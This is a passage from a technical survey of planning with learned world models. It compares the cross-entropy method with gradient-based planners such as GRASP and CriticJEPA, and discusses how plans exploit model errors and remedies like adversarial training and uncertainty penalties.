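The usual alternative is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which needs the value of L but not its gradient. It draws a few hundred action sequences from a normal distribution, computes a rollout for each, and keeps the ones with the lowest L, called the elites. It then sets the distribution's mean and covariance to those of the elites and draws again. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the mean as the plan.

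On the three-action problem, suppose CEM draws 300 sequences around (0, 0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 and keeps the best 30. The new mean is then about 0.9 for each action, closer to the solution than the 0.6 from one gradient step. But CEM uses 300 rollouts, while gradient descent uses one rollout and one backward pass.

Agrawal and colleagues run the cross-entropy method (CEM) for 30 rounds of 300 action sequences, or 9,000 rollouts per plan, while gradient descent uses 100 forward and backward passes. They timed both methods on Push-T, a task in which a simulated agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. On a single A100 graphics processor, planning over one horizon took gradient descent from seconds to a couple of minutes, depending on the number of steps, and took CEM from a few minutes to over half an hour.

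CEM was nevertheless more reliable with the same world model. The following are success rates over 50 trials per task, with both planners replanning and a simulator carrying out the actions:

| Task | Gradient descent | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze (a ball in a maze) | 68% | 92% |
| Wall (two rooms joined by a door) | 80% | 82% |
| Reacher (an arm with two joints) | 42% | 66% |

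The difference on Wall is too small to mean anything, but the other differences are large. Agrawal and colleagues attribute these to plans that exploit the model's errors, and find that gradient descent catches up after they retrain the world model. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) similarly describes gradient planners as faster but more sensitive to inaccurate models and unstable gradients, and therefore uses CEM to evaluate its robotic world models.

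CEM's advantage should shrink as the number of action dimensions grows, because a fixed number of samples covers less of the space. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on Nymeria, a collection of first-person videos with motion capture. Each action has 48 numbers, three for the movement of the pelvis and three for each of 15 joints, so a plan of 16 actions has 768. Their CEM planner refitted its distribution to 16 elites per round, which is very few for searching such a large space. At the longest horizon, CEM ended further from the target pose than gradient descent did, even with the original world model.

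### Gradients through long rollouts

A longer horizon also makes gradient descent harder. By the chain rule, the effect of action aₜ on the predicted final state is

∂ẑ/∂aₜ = J_H · J_{H−1} · … · Jₜ₊₁ · ∂f/∂aₜ,

where Jₖ is the Jacobian of the model at step k, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. In the three-action example every Jacobian is 1. If the model is z′ = 1.1z + a instead, any deviation grows by 10% per step, and in a plan of 50 actions the gradient for the first action is 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107 times the gradient for the last. With 0.9 in place of 1.1, it is only 0.6% of the last one. A step size small enough for the most sensitive action is then far too small for the least sensitive.

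Psenka and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. If the actions can push the state in a direction where deviations grow by a factor λ > 1 per step, the steepest curvature of the loss is at least proportional to λ^(2(T−1)), where T is the horizon. For z′ = 1.1z + a and 50 actions, their lower bound is about 23,000, so plain gradient descent is unstable at any step size above 0.0001. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software library with several of these planners, also describes such badly scaled gradients as the main limitation of gradient-based planning.

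### Routes that first lead away from the goal

If an agent faces a wall with the goal straight behind it and a door some distance to the left, a plan in which the agent walks up to the wall and stops has a fairly low L. A small change towards the door increases the final distance to the goal, so gradient descent keeps the plan as it is. Only a change large enough to take the agent all the way through the door would lower L. Push-T has the same difficulty, because the agent may have to go round the block before it can push from the correct side. Psenka and colleagues plotted the distance to the goal along a successful Push-T plan, and it rises before it falls.

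Agrawal and colleagues also included the intermediate states' distances from the goal in the objective. They doubled the weight at each successive step for the two navigation tasks and halved it for Push-T. This helped or made no difference on their tasks, where the goal is at most 25 time steps away. However, it penalises a detour for every step spent further from the goal, so it is probably less suitable for long routes.

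Another remedy is to start from many random plans and keep the one with the lowest L. *Scalable Planning with Tensorflow for Hybrid Nonlinear Domains* (2017), which plans with equations known in advance, optimises all the starts in parallel on a graphics processor. This is less dependable with a learned model, because the plan with the lowest predicted L may be a bad one. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), Liu, Fang and colleagues ran a gradient planner called H-JEPA three times on 50 tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. H-JEPA plans at three levels, and the upper levels choose intermediate goals for the lower ones. The three runs solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, but 92% of the tasks were solved in at least one run. Using five times as many random starts at the lowest level did not raise the average, which was 70%.

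### Discrete actions

Some actions are discrete. In a gridworld, an agent moves north, south, east or west, and gradient descent can't turn "north" into "east" by small steps, just as it can't turn one token into another. Henaff and colleagues represent the four moves as one-hot vectors, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. For each action, they optimise four unrestricted numbers x and give the model softmax(x). After optimising, they replace each softmax(x) with the nearest one-hot vector.

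The softmax still allows mixtures, such as half north and half south, for which the model has no training data. Adding Gaussian noise to the action vectors while training the world model, without changing the correct prediction, teaches the model to treat a vector close to "north" as "north". This makes the loss smoother around the pure moves. In a small test problem with two actions, networks trained with and without noise made similar predictions for the actions themselves. Between the two actions, the loss had several false minima for the network trained without noise, but sloped smoothly from the worse action to the better one for the network trained with noise.

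On maps of 8 by 8 squares with obstacles, the planner succeeded on 94.0% of new maps with the noise-trained model and on 25.6% without the noise. On maps of 16 by 16 squares, the figures were 66.4% and 7.8%. The plans made without noise consisted of mixtures unlike any real move, and the model predicted far too high a reward for them. Henaff and colleagues compare this to a classifier's confident mistakes on adversarial examples. The world model has to be trained with the noise, so the noise can't help anyone who has only a finished model.

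With the noise, gradient descent on the smaller maps reached a given accuracy in about as many passes through the model as Monte Carlo tree search, a strong method for discrete choices. It can also handle problems that mix discrete and continuous actions, which are difficult for tree search. In one of these, a spaceship has to choose a continuous amount of thrust and one of three signal colours. Henaff and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to imitate the finished plans. On the small maps, this network succeeded 91.4% of the time and chose a move in under a thousandth of a second, compared with 0.03 seconds for the planner.

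### GRASP: making the states variables too

Psenka and colleagues designed GRASP (Gradient RelAxed Stochastic Planner), published in February 2026, for long horizons. Instead of computing the intermediate states by a rollout, the planner treats them as variables and optimises them together with the actions. The starting point is the loss

Σₜ ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²,

where F is the world model, s₀ is the real starting state and the last state is fixed at the goal. Each term measures the gap between the state that the model predicts and the state that the plan assumes next. If every gap is zero, the actions lead to the goal according to the model.

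In the three-action example, the states might start at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each action then has to cover a gap of only 1, and its gradient doesn't pass through any later step. A processor can also compute all the predictions at once. For a linear model z′ = Az + Ba, Psenka and colleagues prove that the steepest curvature is at most 6(1 + ‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) for any horizon. For z′ = 1.1z + a, this bound is about 19, compared with a curvature of at least 23,000 for a rollout of 50 actions. However, the bound covers only the steepest direction, and the number of gradient descent steps needed also depends on the curvature in the flattest direction.

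Control engineers have long used such methods with known equations. With a learned model of images, these methods can produce adversarial states, as the background section mentioned. To make one, Psenka and colleagues took a state s far from the goal g, chose the action "do nothing", and moved s a small distance along the gradient that reduces

‖F(s, 0) − g‖².

The model then predicted that doing nothing would lead straight to the goal, both for ordinary states and for states unlike the training data. An optimiser that can freely adjust the states can therefore close every gap without finding a useful action, by adding a little of the right noise to a state so that the model predicts the agent will jump across the maze.

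The arithmetic of adversarial images suggests why states are more dangerous than actions. A latent state of an image has many more numbers than an action, so many more tiny changes can add up. Psenka and colleagues found that gradients with respect to actions behaved more reasonably, and GRASP uses only those when it evaluates the separate steps. In the backward pass it treats the state that enters F as a constant, written s̄ₜ, which is known as a stop-gradient. The loss becomes

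Σₜ ‖F(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖² + γ Σₜ ‖F(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − g‖².

The second sum is needed because the stop-gradient prevents the optimiser from moving a state to make the next one easier to reach. Without this sum, the states would converge to whatever path the current actions produce, even if it ends far from the goal. The planner works as follows.

1. Place the states on a straight line from the start to the goal, add some noise, and set all actions to zero.
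2. Compute F for every state and action in parallel.
3. Move each action a small step down the gradient of the loss.
4. Move each state part of the way towards the prediction made from the state before it, then add random noise.
5. After every 100 rounds, replace the states with a full rollout from the real start and take 25 ordinary gradient steps on the final distance, changing only the actions.

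Step 4 adds noise because a straight line may lead through a wall. No small change can then reduce the gap between the states on either side of the wall, but random movement may shift the plan onto a route around it. If a prediction stays fixed, the noisy state settles into a normal distribution around it with variance σ²/(4η(1 − η)), where σ is the size of the noise and η is the step size for the states. The exploration therefore stays near states that are possible according to the model. Noise added during a rollout would instead carry over into all later states and could grow.

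The more basic reason for the full rollouts in step 5 is that GRASP's loss ignores the model's state gradients and is therefore only approximate, so ordinary gradient steps are needed to correct the plan. Psenka and colleagues prove that if a differentiable loss ignores these gradients, its minima can't be exactly the possible trajectories. For example, suppose that in a two-step plan the gradient with respect to the middle state never depends on how F responds to that state. Then the loss can't depend on the second prediction, so it can't distinguish a model in which the second step reaches the goal from one in which it doesn't.

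### Results on Push-T

Psenka and colleagues compared GRASP with CEM, with plain gradient descent through rollouts, and with LatCo, an earlier method that optimises states and actions without the stop-gradient. Each cell gives the success rate over 500 trials and the median time of the successful ones:

| Horizon | CEM | LatCo | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4%, 35 s | 15.0%, 598 s | 51.0%, 18 s | 59.0%, 9 s |
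| 50 | 30.2%, 96 s | 4.2%, 1,115 s | 37.6%, 76 s | 43.4%, 15 s |
| 60 | 7.2%, 83 s | 2.0%, 232 s | 16.4%, 147 s | 26.2%, 49 s |
| 70 | 7.8%, 156 s | 0% | 12.0%, 103 s | 16.0%, 80 s |
| 80 | 2.8%, 132 s | 0% | 6.4%, 161 s | 10.4%, 59 s |

At 40 steps, the difference in success rate between CEM and GRASP is within the sampling error, but GRASP is four times as fast. As the horizon grows, CEM gets worse much more quickly than GRASP, and from 50 steps onwards even plain gradient descent does better than CEM. At 80 steps GRASP has the highest success rate, though it fails nine times out of ten. Psenka and colleagues acknowledge that GRASP has no clear advantage on horizons of 10 to 30 steps.

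GRASP's success rate at a horizon of 40 steps was 59.0%. It fell to 46.6% when gradients could flow through the state inputs, to 54.8% without the noise, and to 1.6% without the full rollouts. Plain gradient descent alone reaches 51.0%, so most of the success at this horizon seems to depend on the ordinary gradient steps, with GRASP's new parts providing better starting points for them. A simpler planner, with noise in ordinary rollouts and a goal term at every step, reached 55.8% (±4.4 points), so GRASP's clearer advantage at this horizon is speed.

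The paper states that all these figures measure success under the learned world model, so a plan counts as successful if the model predicts that it reaches the goal. No simulator checks whether the block would really move there. The table is good evidence about which optimiser finds low values of the objective at long horizons, but weak evidence about which plans would work, particularly since the same paper shows that a small change to a state can easily produce a false prediction of success. The stop-gradient prevents this for states, but actions can also exploit a model's errors, and some of the plans counted in the 59.0% may do so.

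### Starting from a good proposal

Several newer planners use gradient descent for less of the search. *Dream-MPC* (2026) takes its first plan from a policy, a network that proposes actions, and improves that plan by gradient descent. It penalises plans the model is uncertain about and reuses earlier plans. The paper claims to be the first in which gradient-based MPC on a learned world model beats an equivalent gradient-free planner. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaces the fixed update rule with a learned one, which computes the next change to the plan from its predicted value and the gradient of that value.

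CriticJEPA, the planner that Liu and colleagues built on H-JEPA's frozen world models, gives the most detailed evidence on how many gradient steps are worth taking. They train a generator on recorded trajectories to propose action sequences that lead from a given state to a given goal. The planner draws many proposals, improves each with a few gradient steps, and carries out the one with the best predicted result. During the gradient steps it minimises the predicted cost plus

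(0.1/d)·‖a − a_prop‖²,

where a_prop is the original proposal and d is the number of entries in the plan. This penalty keeps each plan near an action sequence of the kind found in the recordings.

With five gradient steps, CriticJEPA solved 89.1% of the maze tasks in the simulator. H-JEPA, which takes up to 90 steps from random starts, solved 67.6% and used 26 times as much computation. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of steps on one world model, success rose from 84.0% with no steps to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty. They found a likely reason in H-JEPA's search. The first ten gradient steps lowered the real error after execution from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling.

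Gradient steps are also unnecessary when the proposals are good enough. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, a single proposal solved every trial without search, while H-JEPA solved about half. On Push-T, however, gradient steps raised success with the two-level models from 52.0% to 57.3%, even though the planner compared fewer proposals.

### Physical robots

These gradient planners have been used much less outside simulation than CEM. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) runs CEM on a small onboard computer for real-world navigation, looking eight steps ahead and replanning at every step. *RoboJEPA* (2026) also uses CEM and passes the plans to a robot's controller. It starts each search from the previous plan, so searches after the first need fewer rounds.

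Liu and colleagues tested CriticJEPA only in simulators. The Nymeria videos show real people, but nobody carried out the planned movements. Agrawal and colleagues write that it is not yet clear whether their planner could run reliably on real hardware at a reasonable frequency. Speed alone could be an obstacle. A robot that replans ten times a second must finish each plan within 0.1 seconds, and GRASP's median time for plans of only ten steps was between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds. Plain gradient descent took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on the same tasks, so it too would need fewer steps, a smaller model or a faster processor.

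## Finding and repairing plans that exploit the world model's errors

A plan can reach the goal according to the world model and still fail when a robot or a simulator carries it out. To find such plans, we can compute the planning loss twice for the same actions. The predicted loss, L_model, uses the final state that the world model predicts. The real loss, L_env, uses the final state that the actions actually produce. Agrawal and colleagues track the difference,

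Δ = L_env − L_model.

The model-simulator gap is the plan's loss in the simulator minus the loss the model predicted. If the gap is close to zero, the model predicted the loss accurately, though the plan may still be bad. If it is large and positive, the plan is much worse than the model predicted.

### A plan that works only in the model

Suppose that a world model has learned z′ = z + a from recordings in which every action was between 0 and 1. The real system caps each action at 1, so a larger action has the same effect as 1. The recordings contain no larger actions and therefore give no hint of the cap. The system starts at 0 and has to reach 5 in three actions. With all actions starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent goes as follows:

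| Step | Each action | Predicted loss | Real loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.64 | 4 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.90 |

The actions approach 1.67 each, for which the model predicts a final state of 5 and a loss of 0. The real system stops at 3, so the real loss is 4, as is the gap between the real and predicted losses. Only the first optimisation step reduced the real loss, and the later ones just made the prediction less accurate. Other plans are worse, such as (5, 0, 0), for which the model also predicts a loss of 0 but the real system ends at 1, with a loss of 16.

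If we limit the actions to the range seen in training, the planner returns (1, 1, 1) and correctly predicts a loss of 4. The system still can't reach the goal, because three actions can't move it further than 3, and the real loss is the same as before. But the user can now see from the prediction that the task needs more actions.

Limits on single actions prevent only the simplest errors. A sequence of ordinary actions can still lead to a state that never appears in the recordings, or use a familiar action in a state where nobody tried it.

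### Why the gap grows during planning

Agrawal and colleagues tracked the gap on 50 PointMaze trajectories. It grew as gradient descent improved the plans, but hardly changed when they planned with CEM. They offer two hypotheses about why gradient descent does badly with world models.

- **Unfamiliar states.** Gradient descent changes the actions in whatever way lowers the predicted loss, and this leads the model into states unlike its training data. Its predictions are less accurate there, and each error feeds into the next prediction.
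- **A rough loss surface.** The predicted loss, as a function of the actions, may have many poor local minima and flat regions where gradient descent gets stuck.

A model can have the second problem without the first. Suppose the model in the example learns the cap perfectly, so it predicts z′ = z + min(a, 1). The goal is now 2, and the plan starts with three actions of 1.67. The model correctly predicts a final state of 3 and a loss of 1, so there is no gap. But a small change to any action has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the starting plan. CEM would soon sample some smaller actions and find a better plan.

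CEM can also exploit the model's errors. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested CEM and another sampling planner on published latent world models. On two tasks, the predicted cost of CEM's plans kept falling while the true cost levelled off or rose. Averaging over many sampled plans should help against errors that depend on an exact combination of actions, but it can't help when the model is wrong over a whole region, as in the capped example, where CEM would also choose actions well above 1.

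### Retraining on the planner's own trajectories

Agrawal and colleagues designed a remedy for each hypothesis. Online world modelling addresses the unfamiliar states by adding them to the training data:

1. Take the start and end of a recorded trajectory as the start and goal of a planning task.
2. Plan by gradient descent with the current world model.
3. Carry out the planned actions in the simulator and encode the states that really result.
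4. Add these actions and states to the new training data, train the world model on them, and repeat with another trajectory.

In the capped example, an action of 1.67 would move the system by only 1 in the simulator, and the model would learn the cap from that result. The method is adapted from DAgger, an older imitation learning technique in which an expert gives the correct actions for the situations the learner reaches. Here the simulator replaces the expert.

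Adversarial world modelling addresses the rough loss surface. It is adversarial training applied to a world model f, with changes to both the latent state z and the action a:

min over θ of E[ max over δ_z, δ_a of ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ],

where z′ is the recorded next state. The inner maximum comes from a single FGSM step from a random starting point. Agrawal and colleagues also tried PGD, which took longer and gave similar results. This method needs no simulator, since it only alters existing recordings.

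The table below repeats the original model's success rates with gradient descent and CEM, and adds those of the two retrained models with gradient descent, again using Adam and replanning.

| Task | Original model | Online | Adversarial | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Online world modelling helped only on PointMaze. After adversarial training, gradient descent matched or beat CEM on all three tasks in about a tenth of the time. With 50 trials per task, the six-point lead on PointMaze is only three trials, so it means little. The lead on Wall is larger. An earlier version of the paper gives 94% for both PointMaze and Wall after adversarial training, which is one or two fewer successful trials than in the current version.

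CEM also benefits from the retrained model. In the earlier version, adversarial training raised its success rate from 90% to 98% on PointMaze and from 82% to 94% on Wall. Gradient descent is therefore only about as reliable as CEM when both planners use the retrained model.

### Where the two remedies fail

Online world modelling requires executing the bad plans. In simulation, the only problem is that this is slow. Running 25 time steps took 0.96 seconds in the Push-T simulator and 4.5 seconds in the Wall simulator, compared with 0.03 seconds in the world model. On a physical robot, the plans that would improve the model most are also the most likely to break something.

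Online training can also make some plans worse. Without replanning, success on PointMaze fell after online training from 24% to 14% with Adam as the planner, and from 90% to 62% with CEM. This drop doesn't show in Agrawal and colleagues' results with replanning, because new observations correct many of the errors.

Adversarial training teaches a world model to ignore some real differences between actions. It changes an action slightly but keeps the same training target, even though the changed action leads to a slightly different state. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat and the label stays correct.

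A one-number model shows how far this can go. Let the true system be z′ = z + a, with recorded actions of 1 and −1, and let the model be z′ = z + w·a, where training has to find w. If an attacker can change the action by up to ε, the largest prediction error for w between 0 and 1 is

(1 − w) + wε = 1 − w(1 − ε).

If ε is below 1, this is smallest at w = 1, the correct model. If ε is above 1, it is smallest at w = 0, where the model predicts that actions have no effect. A real network would probably change more gradually. Agrawal and colleagues found the method robust for action changes of up to one standard deviation and state changes of up to half a standard deviation, so the radius needs testing on each new task.

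The benefit also depends on the optimiser and the original model. On Wall, with replanning and the adversarially trained model, plain gradient descent succeeded only 14% of the time, against 94% for Adam. On a task where a robot arm pushes about a hundred small particles into a shape, adversarial training reduced the final error of gradient descent from 0.30 to 0.24 but raised CEM's from 0.22 to 0.28. Planning with IRIS, a different world model, hardly ever succeeded on Wall, and adversarial training raised gradient descent's success rate only from 0% to 8%.

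### Would more data be enough?

Agrawal and colleagues infer from the weak results of online world modelling that more data alone will not make gradient-based planning reliable. Their best evidence is the average error of the model's one-step predictions. On Push-T, the original model made larger errors on the planner's trajectories than on the expert recordings. Online training reversed this, but the planner's success rate stayed at 76%, as we would expect if the loss surface was the main obstacle.

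The capped example supports the inference in principle. With unlimited data, the model would learn the cap and the gap would disappear, but the loss would still be exactly flat above 1 because the real system itself gives no useful gradient there.

The experiment was too small to show much about scaling, however. According to the earlier version, online training used 6,000 trajectories on Push-T and 500 on PointMaze, while adversarial training used 20,000 and 2,000. Each online run went through its data only once. Ten times as many corrected trajectories might have helped on Push-T, but nobody tested this. On a harder version of PointMaze, with the goal 50 time steps away instead of 25, the online method succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 88% for the adversarial method and 70% for the original model. On the corresponding version of Push-T, online training again made no difference, leaving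 success at 16%, and adversarial training raised it only to 26%.

The online results also cover only three simulated tasks and essentially one family of world models. The evidence for adversarial training is broader, since Agrawal and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks, on the motion-capture data from Nymeria, and on LeWorldModel, whose encoder and predictor learn together from pixels. We can reasonably conclude that adversarial training helps gradient-based planning, but it is still a guess that more data cannot do the same.

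### Penalising unfamiliar trajectories

Both remedies change the world model, whereas an older approach leaves it frozen and changes the objective so that the planner avoids actions and states for which the model has little data. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) write in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, "Planning is effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model."

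They showed this on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. A network learned to predict ten measurements from about half a million time steps of operation under a conventional controller. Gradient descent then optimised the valve settings for the next 30 hours to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The resulting plan changed the valve settings abruptly. It did well in the model, but in the simulator the measurements departed from the predictions and the pressure exceeded its limit, even though there were only three controls and plenty of data.

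Their remedy uses a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives recorded data with random noise added and learns to return the original. If the noise is normal with variance σ², the best possible denoiser g satisfies

g(x) = x + σ²∇log p(x),

where p is the probability density of the noisy data. The correction g(x) − x therefore points towards more common data. For familiar trajectories it is usually small, and far from the data it is usually large. The planner maximises

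G − α Σₜ ‖g(xₜ) − xₜ‖²,

where G is the predicted total reward, xₜ is a short window of successive states and actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

In the capped example, suppose that the recorded actions are roughly normal, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the added noise has the same standard deviation. The best denoiser then moves every action halfway towards 0.5, so the penalty for an action a is α(a − 0.5)²/4. With the goal at 5, the planner chooses the following actions:

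| α | Each action | Predicted loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.375 | 0.77 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.625 | 9.77 | 9.77 |

A weak penalty leaves most of the gap, while a strong one removes it but makes the plan so conservative that the real loss more than doubles. We can't determine from the recordings alone that 16 is the right value, because they contain almost no information about the cap, so someone has to try a few plans on the real system.

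On the reactor, the penalised plan reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than the conventional controller, and the predictions stayed close to what happened. Boney and colleagues also tested the penalty on Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors. The world model was PETS, an ensemble of networks that predict the next state and its uncertainty. CEM's average return was 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it. Adam failed completely without the penalty, producing actions that made the simulator unstable, but averaged 12,796 with it. The returns varied by about 3,000, so the penalty clearly helped Adam but may not have helped CEM. On Cartpole, where a single motor swings up a pole, neither optimiser exploited the model and the penalty made no noticeable difference.

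The penalty also depends on a learned network, and an optimiser can exploit that network's errors. Boney and colleagues argue that their denoiser avoids this because it learns the gradient of log p directly. The argument applies if the planner follows g(x) − x and treats g as a constant, much like GRASP's stop-gradient. But in the reported experiments they let the gradient pass through g, because stopping it had brought no benefit. The results so far show that the penalty works in practice, but they do not confirm the explanation.

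Another weakness of measuring unfamiliarity by the size of the correction is that the correction is zero wherever p is flat, including in the valley between two clusters of data. If the recorded actions are all close to −1 or 1, the correction at 0 is zero by symmetry, although nobody ever took that action. In a follow-up, *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) point out that the denoising error is not a proper estimate of log p, which matters for planners such as CEM that compare values. As the penalty, they instead used an energy estimated by a trained network, which equals −log p up to a constant. With CEM on the same PETS models, the average return was 13,052, not meaningfully better than 12,967. The energy penalty did better when the world model had to learn from scratch.

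Both penalties discourage exploration. With the denoising penalty, Half-cheetah was running within a couple of episodes, but its returns did not improve after the first ten and never reached those that PETS achieved after 300. A planner that avoids unfamiliar movements is unlikely to find a better way of running that isn't in the recordings.

### Penalising disagreement between models

An ensemble gives another measure of unfamiliarity. Several world models learn the same task from different random starts or different samples of the data. They tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) gives the usual form of the penalty as

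r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u is the estimated uncertainty, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three models predict the effect of an action of 0.8 as 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, and the effect of an action of 1.67 as 1.67, 1.40 and 1.10. The standard deviations are about 0.008 and 0.23, so the penalty for the larger action is nearly thirty times as high. Methods differ in how they calculate u. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), MOPO typically uses the largest standard deviation across the ensemble. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the variance of the predicted next states and subtracts a multiple of this average at every step of the plan. A pessimistic version of *UMBRELLA* (2021) avoids a separate penalty by using only the trajectories of the ensemble member that predicts the lowest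 total return.

All of these are substitutes for the model's real error. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate that error without knowing the true dynamics. These substitutes fail when the models share an error. If all three models in the example had learned the straight line z′ = z + a, their predictions for an action of 1.67 would be identical, and the penalty would be zero.

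A planner that follows the gradient of an ensemble penalty can also get stuck far from the data. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, show that the ensemble's variance can have local minima there because a few models happen to agree. When they planned a 60-step swing-up of a pole on a cart with an ensemble penalty, CEM was slower than Adam but eventually found better plans. They suggest that its random sampling let it escape the false minima. In a task where each action was a 32-by-32-pixel image, the gradient planner with an ensemble got stuck and produced unrealistic plans, while CEM made very little progress because there were too many variables. Changing the planner therefore helps only when the action space is small.

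Some tasks require a robot to explore places its model can't yet predict. If the robot is looking for an object that is out of sight, a penalty on uncertainty would keep it away from the places where the object must be. For such tasks, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, use a planner that balances progress towards the goal with exploration of uncertain regions. They report improvements of up to 22% in success rate over LeWorldModel.

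### Diagnosing a failed plan

These remedies address different faults, so it helps to identify the fault before choosing a remedy. The procedure below needs a simulator or a system on which failed plans do no damage.

1. **Compare the predicted and real loss at every optimisation step.** Save the plan after each step, then carry out all the saved plans from the same starting state. The final plan alone can't show whether the later steps helped. If real trials are expensive, test perhaps ten plans spread over the run. The two curves usually fit one of these patterns:

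| Predicted loss | Real loss | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls, then levels off or rises | The plan exploits the model | Stop earlier; add a penalty; retrain the model |
| Stays high | Stays high | The search is stuck, or the goal is out of reach | More starts, another planner or a longer horizon |
| Falls | Falls, but the task still fails | The loss is a poor measure of success | Change the loss |
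| Falls | High from the start | The model is inaccurate even for ordinary plans | More or better training data |

A plan can fail despite a low real loss because latent states contain details that don't matter for the task. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) replaced the usual distance between latent states with a cost better suited to planning, and success on two navigation tasks rose by up to 54.7 percentage points. Measuring the model-simulator gap won't expose this fault, since both losses use the same faulty distance.

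Comparing the predicted and real states after each action can also help identify the problem. If the model predicts one step accurately from a real state but drifts over a whole rollout, its errors are accumulating. A shorter horizon and more frequent replanning may be enough to fix this.

2. **Swap the planner.** Run CEM with the same model, start, goal and horizon. If its plan has a higher predicted loss than the gradient plan but a lower real loss, gradient descent has exploited an error that CEM missed. If CEM finds a plan that is better by both measures, the gradient search was probably stuck. Similar gaps for both planners suggest that the model is wrong over a wide region, and changing the planner won't fix that.

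3. **Perturb the plan.** Add a little random noise to the actions, for instance 1% of their standard deviation in the recordings, and predict the loss again for 20 or so noisy copies. A plan that depends on an exact combination of actions will lose much of its predicted advantage. Some tasks really do require precision, such as steering through a narrow door, so carry out the noisy copies as well. If the real loss is just as sensitive, the task is delicate and the model may be right. A stable prediction is weaker evidence. In the capped example, the prediction for actions of 1.67 hardly changes with noise, and it is still wrong.

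4. **Check the distance from the data.** For each state and action in the plan, find the nearest recorded pair, after scaling the variables so that large numbers don't dominate. Do the same for some recordings that played no part in training, which shows what distances are normal. If the gap opens at the same optimisation step as the distances leave the normal range, unfamiliar inputs are the likely cause. Suh and colleagues show how to turn a distance into a limit on the error. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the error at a new point is at most the error at the nearest recorded point plus L times the distance. They suggest estimating L from the differences between recorded points. This works only if the recordings include some of the behaviour that causes the trouble. In the capped example, the model makes no errors on actions between 0 and 1, so the estimate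 of L is zero, and the formula guarantees a perfect prediction for an action of 1.67.

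## Keeping optimised plans and designs close to the data

The denoising penalty in the previous section charged a plan for unfamiliar stretches of states and actions. A generative model, which learns to produce realistic examples, can supply a similar charge for a whole picture, plan or design. Let J(x) be the learned score of x, and let p(x) be the probability that the generative model assigns to it. The optimiser then maximises

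J(x) + w·log p(x)

instead of J(x) alone. With w = 0 it ignores how typical x is, and as w grows its answer moves towards the most typical example in the data. The image priors used for feature visualisation are rough versions of the same idea.

### How the weight moves the optimum

Suppose a design is a single number x, and the recorded designs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then log p(x) is −x²/2 plus a constant. Suppose also that a network has learned from these records that a design's score equals x. The optimiser maximises x − wx²/2, whose derivative, 1 − wx, is zero at x = 1/w.

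The real score might rise in line with the prediction as far as x = 2 and then fall at the same rate. Or it might keep rising as far as x = 4. The optimiser makes the same choice either way:

| Weight w | Chosen x | Predicted score | Real score, if the peak is at 2 | Real score, if the peak is at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

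If the peak is at 2, a weight of 0.5 gives the best design and a weight of 0.25 gives a worthless one. If the peak is at 4, a weight of 0.5 gives a design with only half the achievable score. We would expect only about two of a hundred recorded designs to be above 2, so the records barely help us choose between the two cases. The prior doesn't help at all, because it measures only how common a design is, not whether its predicted score is right. A weight that keeps the optimiser from reaching a false optimum also keeps it from reaching a real one at the same distance from the data.

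We can draw samples with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(J(x)/w) instead of looking for the maximum. In the example, this gives a normal distribution with mean 1/w and standard deviation 1, so the samples centre on the same optimum but vary as much as the original data. Most methods that use diffusion models work by sampling.

### Classifier guidance

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered this process towards a chosen class with the input gradient of a classifier. The method, classifier guidance, follows from Bayes' rule. For an image x and a label y,

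p(x | y) = p(x)·p(y | x) / p(y).

If we take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x, the term for p(y) disappears because it doesn't depend on the image:

∇log p(x | y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y | x).

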